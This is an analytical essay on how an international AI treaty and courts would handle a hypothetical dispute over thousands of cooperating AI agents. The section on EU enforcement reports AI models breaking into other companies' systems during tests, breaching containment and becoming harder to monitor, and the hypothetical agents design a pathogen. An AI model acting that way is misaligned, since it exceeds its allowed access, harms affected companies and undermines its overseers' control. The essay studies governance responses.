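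By 9 March, the Director-General is worried enough to use the emergency power. Lowering the compute thresholds would restrict future training, but State B has finished training its models. Lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters would bring smaller data centres under inspection, but inspectors are already in this one. Redrawing the boundary of restricted research could stop State B's engineers from improving how the agents cooperate, and could stop the agents from doing AI research themselves. It would not stop the agents from working on something else, such as biology.

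Another possible route is Article VII, which lets the Technical Body slow the connections between chips and requires operators to power chips off when the Technical Body cannot rule out prohibited uses. These measures are meant mainly to expose hidden training, which with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference does. Agents that exchange short text messages need very little bandwidth, so the inspectors could probably tell that State B was not training a model, and the Technical Body would have no honest reason to cut the power. Slower connections might not hinder the agents much either.

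Any change the Director-General makes on 9 March expires on 8 April unless the United States and China both approve it. They could also settle the question permanently under Article XIV, which lets the council amend the agreement by consensus. Amendments take effect immediately, without a vote by the other parties. The two governments could add "including any group of cooperating agents" to the definition of AI on 10 March and then ban running such groups. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, State B could decline to be bound by the amendment, but under this agreement it could avoid being bound only by withdrawing. It would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

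State A might act before the council rules. Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is violating the agreement by developing or deploying superintelligence, or is about to. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and State A would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action only afterwards, so State A could decide for itself that the agents amount to superintelligence, destroy the data centre, and later learn that the council disagreed. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but the deadlines apply to State B's replies and not to the ruling.

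The timetable matters much less if State B is the United States or China. It could veto the Technical Body's decisions, block a finding that it had violated the agreement, and prevent any amendment. If it took Protective Actions against somebody else, the council would apparently need its consent to find that it had acted wrongly. The draft comes close to letting the two states most likely to build a dangerous system each interpret the treaty for itself.

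### When the council is split

A secretariat's decision, like a scientific board's finding, can either stand unless the council overturns it or lapse unless the council approves it. If the council is divided, it makes no decision and the default applies. The MIRI draft usually applies a slightly different rule, which lets either member veto a decision alone.

Suppose that the Director-General could classify State B's agents as a single AI, and that the council has two members and acts by consensus.

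| Position of the two members | Stands unless the council overturns it | Stands unless either member vetoes it | Lapses unless the council approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both support the decision | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| One supports it, one opposes it | Stands | Ends | Ends |
| One supports it, one takes no position | Stands | Stands | Ends |
| Both oppose it | Ends | Ends | Ends |

The draft uses the rule in the third column for ordinary changes and the one in the last column for emergency changes after thirty days. A government that openly opposes a change can defeat either kind. If a government is undecided or would rather not state its position, its silence can end an emergency change but not an ordinary one. Vetoing a safety measure in public is embarrassing, and if the agents later killed people, everyone would know which government had blocked it. It is much easier to let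 a measure expire while officials "continue to study the matter", so the most urgent changes are also the easiest to end quietly. An official who can act without asking anyone should probably need approval soon afterwards, but this requirement makes the thirty days less useful than they look.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, whereas one under the draft goes ahead only if the draft's own council approves it by consensus. Either the United States or China can therefore prevent an inspection anywhere, including on its own territory. The convention's rule has been little tested, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first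 25 years.

### The case for two vetoes, and the objection to it

Scher and colleagues want the secretariat to adjust thresholds quickly because fixed ones become less effective as training methods improve. They cite research suggesting that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If that continued for two years after the treaty was signed, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at signing. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. The research ban is supposed to slow such progress, but the secretariat would have to adjust the thresholds whenever the ban failed.

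Scher and colleagues limit the number of vetoes because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to consent. Any such agreement also needs the participation of the United States and China most, and they expect both countries to have an outsized say whatever the treaty provides. If each can block changes, neither can relax the limits alone under short-term pressure or impose new restrictions on the other. The council can add members later, and the draft leaves the choice of members to the negotiators.

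Governments outside the council would have good reason to object, because they would accept inspectors, limits on training and the possible loss of their chips under rules that the United States and China could rewrite without them. While the vetoes protect those two countries from each other, they give no one else protection from a bargain between them. Article IV(4) lets the Technical Body authorise training above the ordinary limits when the Director-General considers it safe. The two governments, which appoint the Director-General, could each let the other's favoured projects through and keep the limits for everyone else.

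Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. They could attend a review conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its discussions. The draft's commentary compares the council to the International Atomic Energy Agency board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members and takes most decisions by majority vote.

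Middle-sized powers have been asking for a larger role. The European Union has backed a call led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and an open letter in November urged EU leaders to support it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Although these proposals are not replies to the MIRI draft, governments that want such a body are unlikely to accept a council on which they have no vote. A larger council would help them only if the new members did not each get a veto, because emergency changes would lapse even more often with ten vetoes instead of two.

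### How the European Commission classifies models

The European Commission can already classify an AI model against the wishes of the company that made it. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes this when its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The EU threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's limit, but crossing it has much milder consequences. The company may keep training and selling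 the model but must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A company whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that this model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks, an opportunity the MIRI presumption does not offer. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the company can request a reassessment, but only after six months and with "objective, detailed and new reasons", under the European Commission's *Article 52*. If the request fails, the company must wait another six months before trying again. The designation stands in the meantime, so a company may have replaced the model before it gets a second hearing.

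The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. A single government cannot block the change, because the governments need a qualified majority to object. This resembles the rule under which a decision stands unless the council as a whole overturns it, and it means the Commission's view usually prevails when its overseers are divided.

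The scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model, but the Commission decides what to do about it. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, they can send a qualified alert to the Commission's AI Office. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but at least half the panel plus one must vote for it, according to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model, ask for safety measures or designate it. Twenty of the experts can also ask the Commission to request information from a company, but the AI Office may refuse.

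The EU rules would fit the test system poorly. Each of State B's models used one two-thousandth of the computing that triggers the presumption, but the European Commission could look beyond training compute. In guidance on AI agents, it states that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it considers a designation, though it calls its views on agents preliminary. However, the Act attaches systemic risk to individual models, and each of these models is harmless alone. The Commission would have to argue that a model is dangerous because of what it can do together with thousands of others, which is a version of State A's argument about the word "system".

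### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff.

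A dispute over scope arose almost at once. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extend in such cases. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape from testing.

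The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that a model in an internal test is exempt even if the test goes badly wrong. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that another company's servers are part of the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these break-ins. The Commission would have a stronger case against a model already on sale, because the exemption would no longer apply.

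The Commission began by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. The scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, on 23 November, the experts were still deciding what to work on first, and the Commission's account does not mention any qualified alert. According to Uuk, the Commission has also asked the two companies about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Asking questions first lets officials learn what happened before they settle whether the Act covers it, but it is slow. The Commission was still asking questions nearly four months after the powers took effect, and State B could run its agents many thousands of times in that period.

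The Commission also depends on the companies for much of what it knows. The November open letter criticizes the Act for basing its strictest duties on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as those about computing use. A company that understated its training compute could avoid the presumption of systemic risk until someone noticed. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because companies partly decide what "frontier" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose these choices without dictating them. In the test system, this disclosure would show whether State B's developers had ever tested the agents together.

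An AI treaty could copy the EU's procedures more easily than its powers. The Commission can impose a classification because EU countries have long accepted that common institutions may bind them and that judges may overrule those institutions. A company can challenge a designation in the EU's courts, but the MIRI draft provides no court where State B could challenge a decision.

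## International courts and tribunals

A court could review a decision by a secretariat or council, or decide the dispute between State A and State B directly. The judges would have no stake in State B's agents, and their judgment would bind both states. But an international court can rule against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction, and State B has little reason to consent once the dispute has started.

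### How a dispute reaches a court

The most likely court is the International Court of Justice, which can interpret any treaty. State A could bring a case most easily if the AI treaty contained a clause accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Under Article IX of the 1948 Genocide Convention, for example, either side can take a dispute about the convention to the Court without asking the other.

Even with such a clause, State A would have to prepare before suing. In 2016 the Court dismissed cases the Marshall Islands had brought against Britain, India and Pakistan over nuclear disarmament, because it found that no dispute had existed when they were filed. Many clauses also require the parties to negotiate first. In 2011 the Court rejected Georgia's case against Russia under the convention on racial discrimination because Georgia had not tried to negotiate about that convention. State A should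 therefore protest in writing and offer talks about the meaning of "system" and "training" well before it sues.

About 70 states have also made declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction more generally, in disputes with other states that have done the same. Australia relied on such declarations when it sued Japan over whaling.

If neither state has consented in advance, they can sign a special agreement to put a question to the Court, as Indonesia and Malaysia did over two disputed islands. Governments tend to do this when they care more about settling a dispute than winning it. State B would probably refuse because it benefits from delay.

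An advisory opinion does not require State B's consent. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council can ask the Court any legal question. Other UN bodies and agencies can ask legal questions about their own work if the General Assembly has authorised them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its conference and its Executive Council request opinions, subject to the same authorisation. Neither requested one after the vote on knockout gas, although Russia and its allies had raised a purely legal question about the conference's powers. If an AI treaty had a similar provision, its conference could ask whether "system" can include a group of agents, and the Court could answer without finding out what State B's agents do.

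A judgment binds only the states in the case, but Article 63 of the Court's Statute lets other states intervene when the case concerns the meaning of a treaty to which they are parties. The Court's interpretation then binds the states that intervened too. New Zealand intervened in the whaling case. If 40 other parties intervened in a case between State A and State B, the Court's interpretation of "system" would bind 42 states.

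Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice, such as its 2025 opinion on climate change, are normally not binding. But a treaty can require the parties to a dispute to accept the opinion as decisive, as the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities does for certain disputes.

### What the United States, China and Russia accept

The three governments have different positions on the same clause of the Genocide Convention. China does not accept it. The United States accepts it only if it consents to each case, so the Court dismissed Yugoslavia's case against it over NATO's bombing in 1999. The Soviet Union withdrew its objection in 1989, so Ukraine could use the clause to sue Russia in 2022.

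The United States accepted the Court's jurisdiction generally in 1946, with reservations, and later agreed to let five of the Court's judges draw its sea boundary with Canada in the Gulf of Maine. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, lost that argument, stopped taking part in the case and ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. After the Court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

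China has followed rulings on trade. In 2014 it lost a WTO case about its export limits on rare earths, and it removed the quotas. But it refused to take part in an arbitration the Philippines began over the South China Sea, and it declared the 2016 award void.

Russia has defended several cases at the International Court of Justice, but it continued its military operations in Ukraine after the Court ordered it to suspend them in March 2022.

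All three governments have been more willing to accept binding rulings on trade than on the use of force. They would have to decide whether advanced AI belongs with trade or with the use of force, since the same agents might both write commercial software and look for weaknesses in another country's defences.

### Gene-edited plants under a 2001 directive

EU countries have accepted a court whose interpretations bind all their national courts. In July 2018, in the case *Confédération paysanne*, this court had to apply an old definition to a new technology.

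A 2001 directive requires companies to assess the risks of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), obtain authorisation and label them. A GMO is an organism whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally. The directive exempts organisms made by mutagenesis, which changes an organism's own genes without adding foreign DNA. Plant breeders had done this for decades by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals and keeping any useful mutants. Newer tools such as CRISPR let breeders edit a gene of their choice.

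Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations objected to France's exemption for mutagenesis. They were particularly worried about crops that tolerate weedkillers. France's highest administrative court asked the EU court how to read the directive.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) summarises a ruling that these organisms are GMOs because mutagenesis alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. The GMO directive exempts only techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record. The judges reasoned that newer techniques might carry risks similar to those of adding foreign genes, because they can have the same effects and produce new varieties much faster than conventional mutagenesis. Exempting them would therefore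 undermine the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment, and would conflict with the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before they have full proof of it.

The text allowed a different result. Six months earlier, the court's Advocate General, Michal Bobek, had concluded in his independent opinion to the judges that the directive in principle exempted mutagenesis, according to Agence Europe's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are not, in principle, governed by GMO regulation*.

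EU Law Analysis (2018) reported that some scientists called the ruling "catastrophic" or "absurd". Professor Jansson, a plant scientist who had photographed a gene-edited cabbage before and after the judgment, told *Nature*, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." Legally, the cabbage had been a GMO all along, because the judges were interpreting a directive from 2001. If a tribunal ruled for State A, State B would likewise learn that it had been breaching the treaty since it first switched on its agents.

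The ruling left open a question about the exemption, so the French court had to ask the EU court again. In 2023 it held that applying an older, random technique to cells in a laboratory, instead of to whole plants, did not by itself remove the exemption.

EU lawmakers eventually changed the rules by adopting Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). The European Parliament announced the vote in *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The regulation treats gene-edited plants like conventional ones if they have only a few changes of a kind that ordinary breeding could have produced. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GMO rules, as do plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers, which were the French farmers' main concern.

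The new regime will apply only from 2028, so the 2018 ruling still governs gene-edited plants. The ruling will matter for longer for gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms because, as Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out, the EU still has no separate route for them.

State A could point out that the judges relied on the directive's purpose. But the plants already fell within the directive's broad definition, so the judges only had to limit an exemption. State A has to fit the agents into the treaty's definition. A mistaken reading of an AI treaty would also be harder to correct, because every party might have to consent. The EU's legislature can overrule its court's reading of a directive without every government's agreement, and doing so still took eight years.

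The new regulation also makes the breeding method less important and relies mainly on the plant's resulting genes. The model clause has the same weakness as the 2001 directive because it refers to a method (training) as well as to the danger.

### Flat screens under a 1996 agreement

A WTO panel dealt with a similar problem in *EC–IT Products*, but relied less on purpose and more on wording. In 1996, the main trading countries signed an agreement to remove import duties on listed information technology. The EU later charged duties of up to 14 per cent on some flat computer screens, television set-top boxes and printers that could also scan or copy. The United States, Japan and Taiwan complained in 2008.

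According to Conconi and Howse (2012), in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products*, the EU argued that these were consumer goods because a screen that could show films was more like a television than a computer part. The EU also argued that the agreement, which removed duties on only some products, should cover such multifunctional products only after its signatories had reviewed the list. State B could reasonably say the same about groups of agents.

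In *European Communities and its Member States* (2010), the WTO panel began with the ordinary meaning of the EU's commitment, which covered "flat panel display devices" for computers and certain other products. Those words did not limit a screen's size or type of connector, or require it to work only with a computer. A screen with a common digital connector that came into use after the agreement was still a flat panel display device. If negotiators had wanted to cover only a particular technology, they could have said so in the text.

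The EU also pointed out that its commitment on set-top boxes mentioned a "modem", which in the 1990s usually meant a device for telephone lines. The panel read the word as describing a function, connecting to the internet, so boxes that used Ethernet or a wireless network qualified too. However, a box with enough other functions might no longer be a set-top box, and officials would have to judge such products individually.

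The panel considered evolutionary interpretation unnecessary for the screens, because the ordinary meaning of the commitments already included them. It also gave little weight to the agreement's stated wish to encourage new technology. This reasoning is more cautious than Conconi and Howse's account, which says the panel stressed the need to interpret the commitments dynamically.

The EU lost and did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the report in September 2010. Many of the agreement's signatories later negotiated the kind of update the EU had wanted, and in 2015 they agreed to add 201 products to the list.

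Judges who used the panel's method would probably agree with State A that "system" is a general word that can include a group. The phrase "whose training makes it capable" is harder for State A, because it looks like a limit that negotiators added on purpose. State A could argue that "training", like "modem", names a function and should be read broadly. But a modem that uses a wireless network still performs the function of connecting a box to the internet, while agents that only exchange messages may not be learning anything that lasts. State A would therefore probably lose on the meaning of "training", and losing on that word would decide the case against it.

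### Technical knowledge and secrets

Judges could interpret the agreement correctly and still misunderstand the AI system. In 2010 the International Court of Justice decided a case between Argentina and Uruguay about pollution from a pulp mill. Two dissenting judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, criticised the majority for weighing complicated scientific evidence without appointing experts to advise the court.

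Article 50 of the Court's Statute allows it to appoint experts. In a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court sent two experts to examine a shifting stretch of coast before the judges drew the sea boundary. In the invented case, it could appoint engineers to run State B's agents separately and together, so that the tests would not favour either state's reading.

Experts can't always say what a rule's words mean. In *EC–IT Products*, the WTO panel asked the secretariat of the World Customs Organization what "of a kind" meant in a rule about computer equipment. The secretariat replied that the responsible committee had considered defining the phrase and decided not to, apparently leaving each country's customs officials to decide what it meant. The panel then had to interpret the rule on its own.

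Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. The Court can ask a government for documents but cannot seize them. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain cited naval secrecy and refused to produce certain orders, and the Court drew no conclusion against it. But Albania alone controlled the waters where mines had damaged two British warships, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence to show that Albania had known about the mines. State A could ask for the same treatment, since State B controls the data centre and the logs.

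The Court can hold closed hearings, and a treaty could require the Court's experts to keep what they learn confidential. The experts might report, without revealing the design, that the agents had produced a workable pathogen in two of 1,000 runs. State A would want that protection as much as State B would, because a public judgment that explained how to make the pathogen would be dangerous.

### Delay and defiance

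Litigation is slow. The panel in *EC–IT Products* reported about 27 months after the first complaint. The EU had used its right to block the first request for a panel (WTO, 2008). The whaling case took 46 months, and the 2026 advisory opinion on the right to strike came 30 months after the request.

Some procedures are much faster. When a country detains a foreign ship, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea can order its release. The timetable allows 15 days before the hearing and 14 days after it for the judgment. The tribunal's first such case, about an oil tanker held by Guinea, took three weeks in 1997. But the tribunal only had to decide whether Guinea should release the ship in return for a financial guarantee. A dispute about what 8,000 AI agents can do would need more time. The International Court of Justice also has a chamber for summary procedure, but both sides must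 agree to use it, and no states ever have.

An interim order would help State A more. The Court can order a state to stop doing something while a case continues, and it ruled in 2001 that these orders are binding. State A would have to show that the Court probably had jurisdiction, that its claimed rights were plausible and that it faced an urgent risk of irreparable harm. It would not yet have to prove that its reading of "system" was correct. The Court ordered Russia to suspend its operations in Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine filed the case. A similar order would require State B to keep the agents switched off for the years the case would take.

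A treaty could also create a standing panel of arbitrators, with lawyers and engineers appointed before any dispute began. That would save the months that governments often spend choosing a tribunal. The panel could have 60 days to decide, and the treaty could bar appeals.

Sending technical disputes to engineers and legal disputes to lawyers would be less satisfactory. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan sends technical differences to a neutral expert and other disputes to a court of arbitration. In 2007 the neutral expert, Swiss engineer Raymond Lafitte, decided a disagreement about the design of an Indian dam. Later, the two countries could not agree which procedure should handle disputes over two other dams. The World Bank started both procedures in 2022, and India refused to take part in the court of arbitration. State A and State B could easily have the same preliminary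 argument over whether "capable" is a technical word, so one panel should hear the whole case.

A ruling helps only if State B complies with it. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can act against a state that defies a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such action, as the United States did after losing the Nicaragua case. A state may also comply for a while and then leave the agreement. Japan cancelled the permits for its whaling programme after losing a case at the Court in 2014, began a redesigned programme the next year and withdrew from the whaling convention in 2019.

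A judgment in State A's favor would help it even if the other state ignored the ruling. The judgment would largely remove the risk that State A's countermeasures are unlawful because it misread the treaty, and would make it harder for other governments to treat the two sides as equally justified.

### When a state judges its own security

State B might accept the Court's jurisdiction and still avoid losing if the treaty had a security exception that let each party judge its own needs. The main global agreement on trade in goods has such an exception. It lets a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or takes place in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

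Russia relied on the last of these in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. It had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory since 2014. In 2016 it made trucks and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and it banned some goods from transit altogether. When Ukraine complained to the WTO, Russia replied that it alone could decide whether the exception applied and that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that a panel could not rule on a country's use of the exception.

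The WTO panel disagreed in April 2019. The words "which it considers" in the exception could let a country decide only whether its action was necessary, or also what its essential security interests were, or even whether there was an emergency. The panel rejected the widest reading because the listed circumstances would then place no limit on the exception. It held that the panel decides, as a matter of fact, whether an emergency exists. Armed conflict or a serious crisis can qualify, but ordinary political and economic disputes cannot.

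Countries have much more freedom over the rest, as long as they act in good faith. They must describe their security interests well enough to show that these are genuine, and their measures must be a plausible way to protect those interests.

Russia met this test with little effort. It asked a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and a border the neighbour no longer controlled, rather than describing the emergency. When asked how close this was to reality, its representative cited information that Russia could not disclose and pointed to a Ukrainian government report that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The panel found Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was so close to war.

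Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its position on who decides. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, calls it unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach. A working group at Ukraine's economy ministry advised against an appeal, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Economy Ministry working group recommends refraining from appeal to WTO*, and the ministry said parts of the panel's report were good for Ukraine's trade interests.

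The United States has not accepted the panel's reasoning. In December 2022, other panels rejected its argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, finding no emergency of the required kind. The United States refused to remove the tariffs and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had been blocking the appointment of new members.

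If the AI treaty copied the trade exception and State B claimed that its agents protected its power grid from cyberattacks, State B would first have to prove an emergency. A military crisis might qualify, but competition with State A over AI would not. State B would then need to show only a plausible connection between the agents and defending the grid. It could therefore win even if State A proved that the agents could also design pathogens.

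The case might not settle what "system" means. The panel in the Russian case considered the exception before the trade rules that Ukraine said Russia had broken, although it also explained how it would have applied those rules in normal times. A court could likewise explain how the agreement would otherwise apply to State B's agents, or it could stop once it found that the exception applied. The trade exception also lets a country withhold information when it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. If the agreement copied this provision, State B could use it to keep the Court's experts from seeing the logs.

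The drafters could weaken this defence by leaving out the words "it considers". The International Court of Justice would then decide for itself whether the agents were necessary, as it did in 2003 when it rejected the United States' security defence for attacks on Iranian oil platforms. Alternatively, the drafters could omit the exception. A treaty about mass death already concerns security, and most governments could offer some defensive reason for running a dangerous system.

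The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general security exception. It lets a party withdraw on 90 days' notice if the party decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Under such a clause, State B would still judge its own security, but it would have to leave the treaty openly and give up its benefits. Until the notice period ended, the treaty would bind State B, and State A could ask the Court to order the agents switched off.

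## Evolutionary interpretation: when old words cover new technology

To rule on State B's agents, a court would first have to decide whether to read the treaty's words as states understood them at signing or as people use them now. Engineers may use "system" differently in 2035 than they did in 2027. Lawyers defend evolutionary interpretation, which applies the later meaning, on two grounds. The first is that the parties intended the term's meaning to change, so updating it follows their original wishes. The second is that the treaty could no longer achieve its purpose if the old meaning stayed fixed.

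Evolutionary interpretation is needed only when a word's old meaning would exclude the new technology, and often it wouldn't. A treaty from 1900 about "vehicles" would cover an electric car, because the car is a vehicle in the 1900 sense of the word. The WTO panel on information technology took this view of flat screens with newer connectors.

### Tourists on the San Juan River

The test that the International Court of Justice uses comes from a dispute over the San Juan River. In 1858 Nicaragua and Costa Rica agreed a border that follows the river's Costa Rican bank for about 140 kilometres. Nicaragua received sovereignty over the water, and Costa Rica received a perpetual right to navigate that stretch "con objetos de comercio". Costa Rican boats later carried tourists there, and Nicaragua argued that the right did not cover carrying tourists.

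In *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the International Court of Justice interpreted the disputed words one at a time, much as a court would have to do with "system" and "training". Nicaragua translated "con objetos" as "with articles", which would have limited the right to boats carrying goods for sale. The Court preferred Costa Rica's translation, "for the purposes of", mainly because the rest of the sentence made no sense otherwise. Both countries had also used that translation in the English versions of the treaty they submitted in 1887 to US President Grover Cleveland for an arbitration.

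The remaining question was the meaning of "comercio". Nicaragua said that in 1858 commerce meant trade in goods, and that nobody was carrying tourists on the river then. Costa Rica wanted a meaning wide enough to include villagers visiting one another and officials providing public services. The Court rejected both positions.

The Court answered Nicaragua that parties using a generic term must know its meaning is likely to change. If they also make the treaty for a very long period, or with no end date, the Court presumes that they intended the term's meaning to evolve. "Comercio" was generic because it referred to "a class of activity", and the treaty was perpetual, so the word's present meaning applied. That meaning includes carrying passengers who pay more than a token price. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, in Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ’s Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009),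 summarises the ruling as applying the word's 2009 meaning rather than its 1858 meaning.

The presumption applies only "as a general rule", so a state can rebut it by proving that the parties wanted a fixed meaning. The best proof would be a clause that freezes the definition.

The Court's rejection of Costa Rica's reading would help State B. That reading would have covered nearly all navigation, so the words "for the purposes of commerce" would have had almost no effect. State A's broad reading of "training" has the same defect. The Court also left police boats and free public services outside "comercio", which shows that a word's meaning can evolve and still have limits.

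The judges did let people on the Costa Rican bank use the river for needs such as school and medical care, but they inferred this from the treaty as a whole. State A might argue similarly from the AI treaty as a whole. But the Court presumed that the two countries had not meant to cut off villagers who had depended on the river since before 1858, and a presumption based on such long dependence could not apply to a new kind of machine.

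### Two judges who took other routes

*Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov* (2009) agreed that Costa Rica could carry paying tourists but found no evidence that either country had intended the meaning of "comercio" to evolve. He thought Nicaragua was unlikely to have granted a right that would keep growing to its disadvantage. He relied instead on later conduct, since Costa Rican companies had run tours for at least a decade and Nicaragua had never protested.

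Guillaume (2009), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*, doubted that the presumption applied and didn't need to rely on it. In the mid-nineteenth century, boats on the San Juan carried emigrants travelling from the east coast of the United States to California. The drafters had therefore probably meant from the start to include paying passengers, a category that covers tourists.

Guillaume's route would be the safest of the three for State A. It requires only proof that people already called a group of cooperating programs a "system" when states signed the treaty, and State B could not complain that a court had changed the bargain.

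### Where the presumption came from

Since at least 1971, the International Court of Justice has treated some treaty language as evolving. After the First World War, South Africa administered South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate from the League of Nations. The League's founding treaty called the well-being and development of the peoples in mandated territories "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa took the view that its type of mandate was close to annexation. *Namibia (S.W. Africa)* (1971) rejects this because the concepts in the text "were not static, but were by definition evolutionary". The judges treated the parties as having accepted this in 1919. After fifty years of decolonisation, they had little doubt that the trust was meant to end in self-determination and independence.

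In 1978 the same approach defeated the state that had brought the case. Greece had sued Turkey over rights to the Aegean seabed, relying on a 1928 treaty about settling disputes. When Greece joined that treaty in 1931, it excluded disputes about its own "territorial status". It argued that this exclusion could not cover the continental shelf, the seabed off a country's coast, because the legal idea of a shelf was unknown in 1931. The International Court of Justice replied that "territorial status" was a generic term whose meaning presumably followed the law as it changed. It added that Greece was being inconsistent, because Greece wanted the word "rights" in the 1928 treaty to include rights over the shelf, which had been just as unknown at the time. The Court held by 12 votes to 2 that it had no jurisdiction (*Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case (Jurisdiction of the Court)*, 1978).

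Evolutionary interpretation can widen an exception as easily as a duty. If an AI treaty exempted "safety research", a state could argue that the phrase had come to include running thousands of AI agents together to see what they do.

### Words that courts have refused to update

Courts have also kept some words at their original meaning. The International Court of Justice did this with "dispute" in an 1836 treaty between the United States and Morocco, and with the "centre of the main channel" of an African river in an Anglo-German treaty of 1890. The International Law Commission observes that the words given a fixed meaning are mostly specific terms, such as "main channel" or the "mouth" of a river, while those whose meaning evolved are more general. This describes the cases fairly but is an unreliable test, since "dispute" seems just as general as "commerce".

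Guillaume recounts that in 1989 an arbitral tribunal applied both approaches to a 1960 agreement between France and Portugal, which had drawn a sea boundary between what are now Senegal and Guinea-Bissau. The tribunal held that the agreement did not divide the two countries' exclusive economic zones, a legal category that did not exist in 1960. It also held that the agreement did divide the continental shelf, including the area that later law added, because lawyers in 1960 already knew that the shelf's outer limit could move.

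The Commission did not turn these cases into a rule. It left the question of timing out of its 1966 draft of the Vienna Convention because a comprehensive rule would have been too difficult to write. Conclusion 8 of its 2018 conclusions provides only that later agreements and practice "may assist in determining" whether the parties presumably intended a term to be capable of evolving. In the commentary, the Commission takes no general position between fixed and evolving readings, and advises caution in each case. It treats an evolving meaning as one possible result of applying Articles 31 and 32, so an interpreter has no separate method for reaching one when those articles support a fixed meaning.

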